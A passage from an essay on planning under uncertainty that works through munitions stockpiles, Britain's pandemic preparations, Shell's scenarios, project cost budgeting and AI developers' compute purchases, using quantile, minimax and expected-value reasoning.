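The shortage soon constrained the war with Iran as well. By August 2026 the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and President Trump had reportedly called off a major attack because of a lack of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The administration has at times denied that there is a shortage. In November, CSIS warned that American forces might have to fall back on weapons with a range of under 300 miles (Fletcher, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, 2026).

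### Was it misallocation?

Small munitions stocks were defensible in the 1990s, when the United States had no rival its size. They became much harder to justify after 2018, when the Pentagon's strategy made competition with China and Russia its main concern. Many analyses before the Iran war had found the stocks too small for a war with China. In late December 2025, the Army's chief of staff, Randy George, warned that the shortage of missile defence munitions would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

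The Pentagon was meanwhile buying ships and aircraft for a war with a major power. No decision rule recommends buying a destroyer because such a war is possible and then leaving it short of missiles because the war is unlikely. CSIS traces the imbalance to the budget process, in which the services often cut munitions to pay for other things. A ship serves for 30 years and visibly deters enemies, while a missile sits in a bunker.

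The quantile rule gives a rough idea of how large a stock should be. A THAAD interceptor costs $15.5 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If each missing interceptor let through a missile that did $150 million of damage (an invented figure), having it would save a net $134.5 million, while buying one that wasn't needed would waste $15.5 million. The right stock would then be at about the 90th percentile of need, far above the median, which could be close to zero for a weapon that isn't needed in most years. CSIS assumes that missiles last 20 years, so on these figures the Pentagon should stock enough for a major war unless the chance of one in that time is below about 10%.

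Waiting for a signpost would not have been enough. CSIS estimates that an order now takes about 52 months from the budget to the last delivery, including 36 months before the first missile arrives. The Iran war began 48 months after Russia invaded Ukraine. With the older 24-month wait for the first missile, the total would have been about 40 months, so an order placed immediately after the invasion could have arrived just in time. Manufacturers also had very little spare capacity. After the Cold War, defence companies merged, reducing the number of prime contractors from 51 to 5, and reorganised for efficient peacetime production because the ability to expand quickly seemed wasteful.

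The Pentagon is now spending heavily to catch up and has asked for 785 Tomahawks and 3,203 Patriots in the 2027 budget. Patriot production is to rise from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, and THAAD production from 96 to 400, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* JINSA, which advocates a strong military, estimates in *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) that even with full funding, stocks of four key missiles would take three and a half to six years to reach what the 2026 strategy requires.

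More spending can also go to the wrong weapons. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production and funding to its needs. The Army expanded production of 155 mm artillery shells in response to shortages, which aid to allies had made worse, but did not tie the increase to the department's total requirement. GAO warned that without a plan the services risk buying more of some munitions than they need. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Army has already cut one new shell plant from three production lines to two.

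There is also a case for having used the missiles. The apparent reasoning, according to CSIS, was that it is better to win the current war decisively than to save weapons for one that may never happen. Suppose an interceptor prevents 10 units of loss if fired now, or 200 if kept for a war with China that breaks out before a replacement arrives. Firing it now is right if the chance of that war is below 5%. But empty magazines could make that war more likely, just as defending a road lightly makes an attack along it more likely. Park thinks that America's recent combat experience, which China lacks, may preserve deterrence until the stocks recover.

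### The cost of preparing for the worst

Planning for the worst case can waste money on a larger scale. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election and added to the pressure for a larger American arsenal. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The earlier figure was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build. Planners who prepare for everything an enemy could do will often prepare for things it never attempts.

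The armed services and their contractors also benefit from threat inflation, the habit of exaggerating dangers, because larger estimates of the enemy mean larger budgets for the services and more orders for the contractors. In a discussion of the U.S. Army War College's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy*, one speaker accepted that the two-war theory makes strategic sense but thought much of the advocacy for it was about getting the military its supporters already wanted.

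Forces built for the worst war may also be poorly suited to other wars. Around the turn of the century, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman complained that the two-war standard was not producing the capabilities needed for the varied crises that were more likely. American troops then spent years fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon had to rush to buy thousands of mine-resistant trucks after roadside bombs killed many soldiers in lighter vehicles. Also, if one country's preparations for a long war look like preparations to start one, its rival will arm as well, and both may spend more without being any safer.

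Minimax worked for Kenney because the convoy had only two routes and the outcomes differed by a day or two. Over 20 years, the list of things an enemy might do has no obvious end, so a defence ministry applying minimax could always find a worse case to spend money on. The ministry needs at least rough probabilities to decide which cases are too unlikely to fund.

That judgement matters less when the hedge is cheaper. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026), wants precise weapons that ordinary commercial factories can make. The LUCAS drone, an existing example, costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles. The price of one JASSM would buy 74 of them. Each drone carries only 40 pounds of explosive, compared with the JASSM's 1,000, so it is a poor substitute against a hardened target. But the Pentagon could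 use such drones against many different enemies, and would lose much less if it bought too many.

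## Pandemic planning in Britain: one worst case for every outbreak

Before 2020, British officials planned mainly for a severe influenza outbreak that would kill at least 750,000 people, which is almost the opposite of planning for the median. Many experts in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Covid-19, a coronavirus disease, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain, and ministers abandoned the influenza plan almost as soon as it arrived. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the public inquiry she chairs, Baroness Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A plan for a single catastrophe can fail in the same way as a plan for the median, because both reduce a wide range of outcomes to one.

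### The two scenarios

The government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face. For each group of risks, officials wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of the event. Each scenario had to meet a likelihood threshold and be representative of the consequences. Infectious diseases had two scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for a new disease. The table gives Hallett's figures for both; "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

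| Year | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | New disease deaths | New disease casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die. At that rate, 750,000 people would die if 30 million fell ill, and 820,000 would die if 32.8 million did. The increase in 2019 therefore appears to reflect a larger population rather than new assumptions about the disease.

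The figures for a new disease came from SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002–03 but caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of government experts, said that a similar outbreak was likely but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department used SARS as its only model anyway, which led planners to assume that a new disease would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

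The scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza figures because they thought the effects too hard to predict. For a new disease, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing, finding the people a patient has met, would control the outbreak. The influenza scenario in that assessment had 4,100 times as many deaths, partly because of these assumptions. Nobody considered a new disease that contact tracing could help slow but that still reached pandemic scale.

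### Why nothing lay between them

Hallett received no adequate explanation for the gap. One possible reason is that a coronavirus pandemic seemed less likely than a small outbreak and less deadly than influenza, so it did not stand out for likelihood or severity. Army staff can miss a flank attack for the same reason. Officials also assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

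Preparing for the worst pandemic does not cover every smaller outbreak, because diseases differ in kind as well as size. Floods are simpler, since a wall that holds back a very high tide also holds back a lower one. Britain's 2011 strategy was based on the view that the country would almost certainly be unable to contain a new influenza virus, and that local measures could not be relied on even to buy time. A planner who believes this will prepare to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and will see little use for mass testing or quarantine. But those measures may work well against a disease that spreads differently.

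The strategy was not an example of minimax either, although it concentrated on a worst case. A minimax planner tries to make the worst outcome less bad, whereas the strategy aimed to cope with 210,000–315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this was a strategy for dealing with a disaster instead of preventing one. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He accepted that planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails.

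### Multiplying a probability by a worst case

A single scenario can also mislead anyone who tries to calculate an expected loss. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, which suggests a chance of about 3% a year. A minister who multiplies that by the 750,000 deaths in the worst case gets 22,500 deaths a year. This is not the expected loss, because 3% is the chance of a pandemic of any severity and 750,000 is the death toll of one of the worst. In the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, for example, most people who caught the virus had a mild illness.

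To find the expected value, the minister needs the probability of each level of severity. Suppose 60% of influenza pandemics kill 1,000 people, 35% kill 50,000 and 5% kill 750,000. The average is 55,600 deaths per pandemic, or about 1,700 a year at a 3% annual chance. The minister's figure was about 13 times the correct one. The worst pandemics still account for two-thirds of the correct total, so ignoring them would also be a serious mistake.

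For new diseases, planning errs in the opposite direction, by understating the expected loss. If there is a 5% chance each year of an outbreak that kills 200 people, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. But if one in 50 of these outbreaks escapes control and kills 200,000, that adds 200 deaths a year, and the 200-death scenario on the national list would account for less than a twentieth of the total expected loss.

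On these invented figures, influenza appears to be 2,250 times as important as new diseases when it is really about eight times as important. Influenza would still deserve the larger budget, and Hallett agrees that it was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. New diseases would also deserve a substantial share, but a planner who relied on the two scenarios would give them almost nothing.

### What planners prepared and what they lacked

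Britain did prepare for small outbreaks. After Ebola spread in West Africa, NHS England set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases and commissioned four centres to treat airborne ones. Each routinely provided two beds, for a total of eight. That is few even compared with the 2,000 casualties in the new-disease scenario, although those patients would not all have needed a bed at once.

In February 2016, officials tested their response to MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The imaginary outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test for the virus with a plan to increase testing capacity, a paper on South Korea's experience, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary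 self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning these actions but did not. Its most senior official later accepted that some remained unfinished, and the paper on South Korea was among them.

Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was far larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an influenza pandemic with 200,000–400,000 excess deaths. They found that the NHS, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand quickly enough. The exercise began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants did not practise for the early weeks, when testing, tracing and border checks are most likely to help.

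From 2008 to 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly referred to a contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it and received only interim plans from two public health agencies. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Hospitals and health agencies could trace the contacts of a few patients, but Britain had no system for testing and tracing on a much larger scale. South Korea had built a network of public and private laboratories after MERS. When Covid-19 arrived, South Korea and Taiwan expanded testing quickly.

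Britain also had no plan for a lockdown, and the 2011 strategy did not mention one. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. The risk assessment had left out both the costs and the benefits of the response. Officials later estimated that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

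These criticisms are easier to make with hindsight. Experts throughout the West had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said he knew of no Western finance ministry that had planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months. But the evidence available before 2020 was enough to show misallocation by the test used for the flood wall. The government's own advisers had declined to say how bad a new disease could be, and in 2005 its Health Protection Agency had reported that contact tracing and isolation could control SARS without a vaccine or a rapid test. Given those beliefs, any decision rule would have supported preparing a paper on South Korea, which would have cost very little.

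The evidence that Britain misallocated effort is stronger than the evidence that it misallocated money. Hallett left stockpiles of protective equipment and the testing system to later reports, so her first report does not establish how much more Britain should have spent, or whether it should have bought less for influenza.

### Could officials have planned for more?

From 2016 to 2020, Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments. She told the Inquiry that no government could reasonably plan for everything. Officials used the assessments to identify useful capabilities and expected to adapt them quickly to whatever happened. Planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources, she said, and her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

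Hammond is right that a long list of scenarios can use up staff time without making anyone safer. But one additional scenario, a coronavirus that spread like influenza, would have closed much of the gap in Britain's plans, because it would have led planners to ask how to test and trace thousands of people a day. Officials also need existing capacity to adapt. A laboratory network built for one virus can often test for another, but a country without such a network must build one during the emergency.

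Exercise Alice suggests that writing more scenarios would not have been enough. Officials already had a detailed coronavirus scenario in 2016 and a list of actions to take, but these made little difference because the department gave nobody the job of carrying out the actions.

Concentrating on the worst case can also leave a country unready for milder pandemics, which are more likely. In a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Deirdre Hine reported concern that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The strategy that followed called for a proportionate response, but Hallett found its guidance on mild, moderate and severe outbreaks too vague to be useful. She wants planners to work out in advance which measures would suit diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% or more of the people infected.

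### Should likelihood count for less?

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the government's method in 2021 and recommended against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because likelihood is often hard to estimate. It wanted officials to consider the impact of each risk and how well prepared the country was. Hallett agrees, as does the former minister Oliver Letwin, who told the Inquiry that very unlikely events still have huge impacts if they occur.

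Their argument is convincing when officials are choosing which scenarios to examine. A likelihood threshold can exclude a scenario before anyone has estimated its harm, and if losses have a fat tail, the excluded scenarios may account for most of the expected loss.

Likelihood matters much more when officials divide a budget. The government's spending on Covid-19 is expected to exceed £376 billion. Suppose a permanent testing and tracing system would reduce the cost of a similar pandemic by a tenth, or £37.6 billion. The system is worth up to £376 million a year if the chance of such a pandemic is 1% a year, but only a tenth of that if the chance is 0.1%. The impact is the same in both cases, so a planner who looked only at impact could not tell which budget was right.

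Letwin's point does not count against the expected-value rule either, because the rule already gives more weight to larger losses. Hallett goes too far in arguing that the cost of Covid-19 proves that spending on preparedness will be "vastly outweighed by the cost of not doing so". This may be true of the pandemic that happened, but a government also has to pay for precautions against many emergencies that never come.

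Capabilities that are useful against many different threats make the problem easier. Officials may have no idea which of four viruses will cause the next pandemic, yet be fairly confident that one of them will cause one within 50 years. The value of a laboratory network that can test for all four depends mainly on the chance that any of them causes a pandemic. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, favoured building such capabilities over writing a detailed plan for every disease.

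### The government's response

In her third recommendation, Hallett called for the British governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases. She wanted them to assess a wider range of scenarios, consider how to prevent emergencies, and examine how one risk could make another worse. She also wanted them to take account of long-term risks, vulnerable people and what the country could do in response.

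In its January reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario alone. It pointed out that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to produce several, and promised to give the variations more prominence. But it kept a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for developing generic capabilities.

Planners can reasonably use a worst case to estimate how much of something the country might need, such as hospital beds or protective equipment, but they would do better to use a range of scenarios to decide which capabilities to build. Contact tracing looks hopeless in a scenario with 32.8 million casualties, so planners who used only that benchmark might never build a tracing system.

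Some of the government's other commitments also move away from relying on a single worst case. The health department is preparing a response plan for diseases that spread through the air, followed by plans for those that spread orally, through blood and sexual contact, by touch, and through carriers such as insects. This number of plans is manageable, which partly answers Hammond's concern about capacity. The UK Health Security Agency is also testing a wider range of assumptions, including scenarios in which countermeasures reduce the harm.

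The UK Government also promised to pilot, by 2026, a method of risk assessment that considers how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. In July, the UK Government (2025) reported that it had begun designing the pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering and was setting up an expert group to advise on it. A separate review, due to begin in late 2025, would consider how to show additional scenarios more prominently. That would help departments notice other possibilities, but the review includes no commitment to pay for the capabilities those scenarios require.

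### Several emergencies at once

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, that Britain was still underprepared. It found that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber-attack, and not with several that happen together or set each other off. Williams (2026), a consultant's commentary also titled *Are we ready?*, reports that the committee wants national risk assessments, departmental plans and exercises to test such combinations.

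The government had already started on part of this. It added an analysis of linked risks to the national assessment in 2023 and is developing software that displays the connections. The Texas blackout illustrates why analyzing linked risks matters, because the grid operator had never added its main risks together.

Hammond's objection is stronger here than it was for pandemics. A list of 80 risks contains 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three, far more than any government could examine in detail. Officials can reduce the work by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of imported medicines. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China and no longer makes any antibiotics itself. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026)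 lists recommendations that include more domestic production and larger reserves of medicines, food and farming supplies.

The committee also wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer. The UK Government (2026) has introduced five officers with that title, but as part of a programme for local resilience forums. A senior official with authority across departments might have prevented the failure after Exercise Alice if the job had included checking that departments finished what they had agreed to do.

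The peers maintain that prevention is cheaper than cure, but whether that holds for a particular reserve depends on how often the country would need it. Suppose a stock of antibiotics costs £1 million a year and would prevent £50 million of harm if imports stopped. It is worth having if the chance of imports stopping is above 2% a year. A war, a pandemic and a cyber-attack might each have a 1% chance a year of cutting off supplies, so a department that assessed them one at a time would reject the stock every time. The chance that at least one of them cuts off supplies is almost 3%, which is enough to justify buying it.

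## Companies: Shell's scenarios, project budgets and buying AI computing power

Unlike a health department or a dam operator, a company can go bankrupt if it plans badly enough, yet many companies still plan around one forecast. The best-known attempt to abandon this practice was at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, led by Pierre Wack from 1971 to 1981.

### Shell before 1973

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the planning system that Shell introduced in 1965. It covered everything from the oil well to the petrol station and looked six years ahead, on the assumption that the market would keep growing as before. Building too much carried little risk, because a year or two of normal growth would use up the surplus. A 10% surplus of refineries lasts about 17 months if demand grows by 7% a year, but almost ten years if it grows by 1%. A single forecast was therefore a reasonable central case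 while growth was reliable, but if growth slowed, the forecast would be wrong and the error would also cost far more.

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. American economic forecasters did well for more than half of the period after 1970 but missed the turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was 2.1% growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

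One of Shell's first group-wide scenarios repeated the old forecast, another tripled the tax that oil-producing governments took, a third halved economic growth and a fourth assumed more coal and nuclear power. Senior managers found them reasonable but had no idea what to do with them, so the planners studied what each producing country would want. Once Iran began to run down its reserves, it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground.

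In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In the first, producers held back supply and prices rose sharply around 1975. In the second, supply stayed plentiful, and the planners used it to show managers how many unlikely things that would require. One version needed very large discoveries in every oil region, and Shell's explorers gave each region a 30% chance of one. If three regions had to succeed and their chances were independent, the combined chance would be 2.7%.

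By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as certain, although they did not know its date or size, so they had replaced one central case with another. They then added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. A new oil facility took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. The phantom scenarios cover half of a minimax regret calculation, which also needs the regret from continuing to expand when the crisis does come. Wack gives no figures for either half.

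The planners told exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and refining managers to expect slow growth. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the warning. The oil embargo of October 1973 convinced most of the others. Shell also gave its national companies more freedom in how they responded, which Wack believes helped Shell adjust faster.

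Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats the usual claim that Shell rose from seventh to second among the big oil companies, and adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause. The dates give reason to doubt it, because the embargo came only 13 months after the September 1972 presentation. A new facility took about five years, so Shell must have ordered most of what it was building in 1973 before its managers saw the scenarios. Any large benefit probably came from reacting quickly after the embargo. Wack could have compared the third of decision centres that acted early with the rest, but published no such comparison.

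It is also hard to say what would count as a failure. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios have never really been about predicting the future. That is a fair description of their purpose, but it lets supporters count a correct scenario as a success and excuse a wrong one as an aid to thinking.

### Evidence from other companies

In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared companies in two British industries, water and IT consulting, in what they called exploratory studies. They found some signs of a link between scenario planning and financial performance. But profitable companies can more easily afford a planning department, so higher profits may lead companies to use scenarios, rather than the reverse.

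Experiments avoid that problem. In a 2013 experiment with graduate students, Meissner and Wulf found that working through a full scenario exercise reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. It also led to better decisions than conventional planning tools did. But the students were working on a business case, while Shell's difficulty was persuading managers who had real refineries to defend. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them. Presentation is part of the problem. In a second article, Wack recalls telling a well-known futurist that his set of six scenarios was impenetrable.

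Neither type of study measures protection against tail losses well. Scenario planning costs money every year but may help only once in a decade or two. A researcher who follows 50 companies through five calm years will record the cost and none of the benefit, just as a researcher studying fire insurance would if none of the companies had a fire.

### Budgets set at the median cost

Median planning is easier to test in construction, where companies and governments write down a cost before they build. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, while only about half would have if the estimates had been medians. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years, and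 Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters deliberately understated costs to win approval. Some of the extra cost may instead come from features added after approval. The estimates would then be less dishonest, but they still wouldn't be any more useful for setting a budget.

An honest planner can make the same mistake by adding up medians. Suppose a project has ten independent tasks, each with a 60% chance of costing £10 million and a 40% chance of costing £20 million. The median cost of each task is £10 million, so the medians add up to £100 million. But four of the ten tasks will typically cost double, which makes the median of the total £140 million. The project has only a 0.6% chance of costing £100 million. The gap arises because the costs are skewed. A task can cost £10 million more than its median but never less, so no savings offset the overruns.

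The means add up to £140 million, which is the correct expected total. A budget of that size still has a 37% chance of running out, and a half-built bridge is worth very little. If each pound of shortage costs the owner 40p in delays and renegotiation, and each pound of unused budget costs 10p, the quantile rule sets the budget at the 80th percentile, which here is £150 million.

Flyvbjerg calculated real percentiles in guidance for the British transport department in 2004. For an even chance of staying within budget, a rail project should add 40% to its first estimate, and for an 80% chance it should add 57%. On a £1 billion estimate, the 80% chance requires setting aside another £170 million. That money could pay for other projects, and managers who know a reserve exists tend to find uses for it.

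An owner with several projects can reduce the cost by holding one reserve for all of them. Twenty projects like the one above would need £3,000 million in total if each had its own budget set at the 80th percentile. A single fund would need about £2,860 million for an 80% chance of covering all twenty, because money left over from the cheaper projects would help cover the more expensive ones. The saving disappears if the overruns have a common cause, such as a jump in the price of steel.

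Some kinds of project also have a fat tail of cost overruns. In 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects, which overran their budgets by 27% on average. One in six overran by an average of 200%. These projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the rest must have finished slightly under budget on average. A company that looked at its typical IT project would see no problem, and an 80th-percentile budget would not cover most of the bad cases. The ability to stop early is a better hedge for these projects.

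### Buying computing power

AI developers have to commit to computing power before they know whether customers will pay for it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used his own company's figures to explain the problem. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to decide in 2026 how much computing power to have in 2027.

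Amodei said that if a company bought $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue came to $800 billion, there would be "no hedge on earth" that could save it. Revenue could easily fall further short of the forecast. If it grew fivefold a year for two years instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion.

The quantile rule supports much bolder buying in another of Amodei's examples, in which a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to develop new models. Each dollar of compute for customers brings in three dollars, so the company forgoes two dollars of profit for every dollar of compute it lacks and loses one dollar for every dollar of compute left idle. Under the rule, it should buy enough to meet the 67th percentile of customer demand. The best percentile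 is higher still because researchers can use whatever compute customers don't.

Amodei described a more cautious policy at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic wanted to buy only as much compute as it was confident it could pay for even if revenue came in at the 10th percentile. This limits the chance that Anthropic can't pay, but within that limit it can still buy enough compute to serve more than 10th-percentile demand. In Amodei's example, a company breaks even at $100 billion of revenue but has enough compute to support $150 billion. If $100 billion were the 10th percentile, the company could pay for its compute in that case and still support up to $150 billion of revenue in a better year. Sources reports that he said his margins determine how much buffer he has.

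Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei in February, thought the purchases were too small for someone who expected the industry to be earning trillions before 2030. He also pointed out that a competitor might buy more, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the risk of buying too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much", according to CIOL. The company made the same case to its investors in April 2026. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and planned to have 30 by 2030. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Kim agreed with OpenAI, having found Anthropic's Claude often unusable because of heavy demand.

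If a shortage of computing power is both more likely and more costly than a surplus, the quantile rule does favour buying more. But Altman's comparison leaves out whether a developer could recover from each mistake. A developer that buys too little loses customers and can try to win them back, but one that buys too much and cannot pay its suppliers may not recover.

OpenAI's sales have since been disappointing. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Insiders mainly blamed the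 poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, and the figures don't prove that OpenAI bought too much compute. They do illustrate that one developer's sales can stall while demand for AI as a whole is booming, a risk the April memo played down.

Anthropic's own compute commitments have grown to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which takes the total from the company's November share-sale filing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the compute, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum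 payments. These contracts are a hedge, but in June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future payments.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic could pay for its compute commitments with no revenue growth, but not if revenue halved. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, it would total about $290 billion, leaving some $160 billion of the commitments uncovered. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion of cash, and the share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Together these would cover the gap, but leave only about $50 billion for staff and everything else. The plan fits Amodei's stated limit as long as he thinks the chance of revenue falling well below its present level is less than about 10%, so on the public figures there is no clear misallocation. OpenAI's purchases are harder to judge because Altman has not said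 how likely he thinks either mistake is.

### Ruin and repeated bets

The quantile rule treats each year's purchase as a separate problem, in which the worst result is some wasted money. Bankruptcy also destroys the profits of every later year. To include it, let V be the value of staying in business, and let h(q) be the amount by which one more unit of compute raises the chance of bankruptcy. The company should add units only while

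u × (1 − F(q)) > o × F(q) + V × h(q).

In Amodei's example u is 2 and o is 1, so at the median of demand, another $1 billion of compute gains $0.5 billion on average. If survival is worth $500 billion, the company should not buy it if doing so raises the chance of bankruptcy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Small risks also add up. A company that takes a 10% risk of failure every year, independent of other years, has only a 35% chance of surviving ten years.

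Repeated bets can go badly even when no single loss wipes out the player. The physicist Ole Peters uses an example in which a player stakes everything on a coin toss each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so median wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. The table follows a player who starts with £100.

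| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110 | £90 | 25% |
| 10 | £163 | £59 | 38% |
| 20 | £265 | £35 | 25% |
| 100 | £13,150 | 52p | 14% |

The mean is high because a few very lucky players become enormously rich. Focusing on the median is cautious here, since it reflects the common losses and leaves out the rare, huge gains. In the flood example it was reckless, because the rare outcome that the median left out was a severe loss.

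It also limits Stuart Armstrong's argument that the median and the mean recommend similar policies over a lifetime of choices. His argument holds when gains and losses are added together, as with many small insurance claims. But when each result multiplies what is left from the last one, the median and the mean move further apart with every round.

A median planner can still take the bet by staking only part of their wealth. If the player stakes a quarter each time, they gain 12.5% or lose 10%, and median wealth grows by about 0.6% a round, reaching £186 after 100 rounds. This stake makes median wealth grow fastest in the long run. Amodei's policy is similar, since Anthropic buys a great deal of compute but less than its most optimistic forecast would justify.

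Economists can reach the same answer using expected values. If the player's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, maximising expected utility also means staking a quarter. The error is to maximise expected money when a loss reduces what the player can stake next time. But expected money is a good guide for an investor with small stakes in a thousand independent companies, because gains from the successful companies cover losses from the failures. Such an investor may reasonably want each company to take more risk than its managers would like.

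### When someone else bears the loss

Limited liability gives shareholders another reason to like risk, because they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company invests $20 billion of its shareholders' money and borrows $80 billion, interest-free for simplicity, to build data centres. The data centres will be worth either $150 billion or $30 billion, with equal chance. The average is $90 billion, so the project loses $10 billion on average. But the shareholders receive either $70 billion or nothing, an average of $35 billion on their $20 billion. The lenders receive either $80 billion or $30 billion, an average loss of $25 billion.

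Lenders who understood this would ask for $130 billion back in the good case, and the shareholders would then drop the project. Limited liability therefore does the most harm when creditors misjudge the tail risk or expect a government rescue, or when the losses fall on people who never agreed to bear them.

The arrangements in AI are complicated enough to make misjudgement plausible. Forkast reports that separate companies set up for the purpose hold $71 billion of debt for Anthropic's leased chips, which keeps the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. For about $30 billion of the safest debt, the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value, so those lenders depend on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's. The guarantee protects them if Anthropic alone gets into trouble, but less so if the whole industry does, because Broadcom would probably be losing orders at the same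 time.

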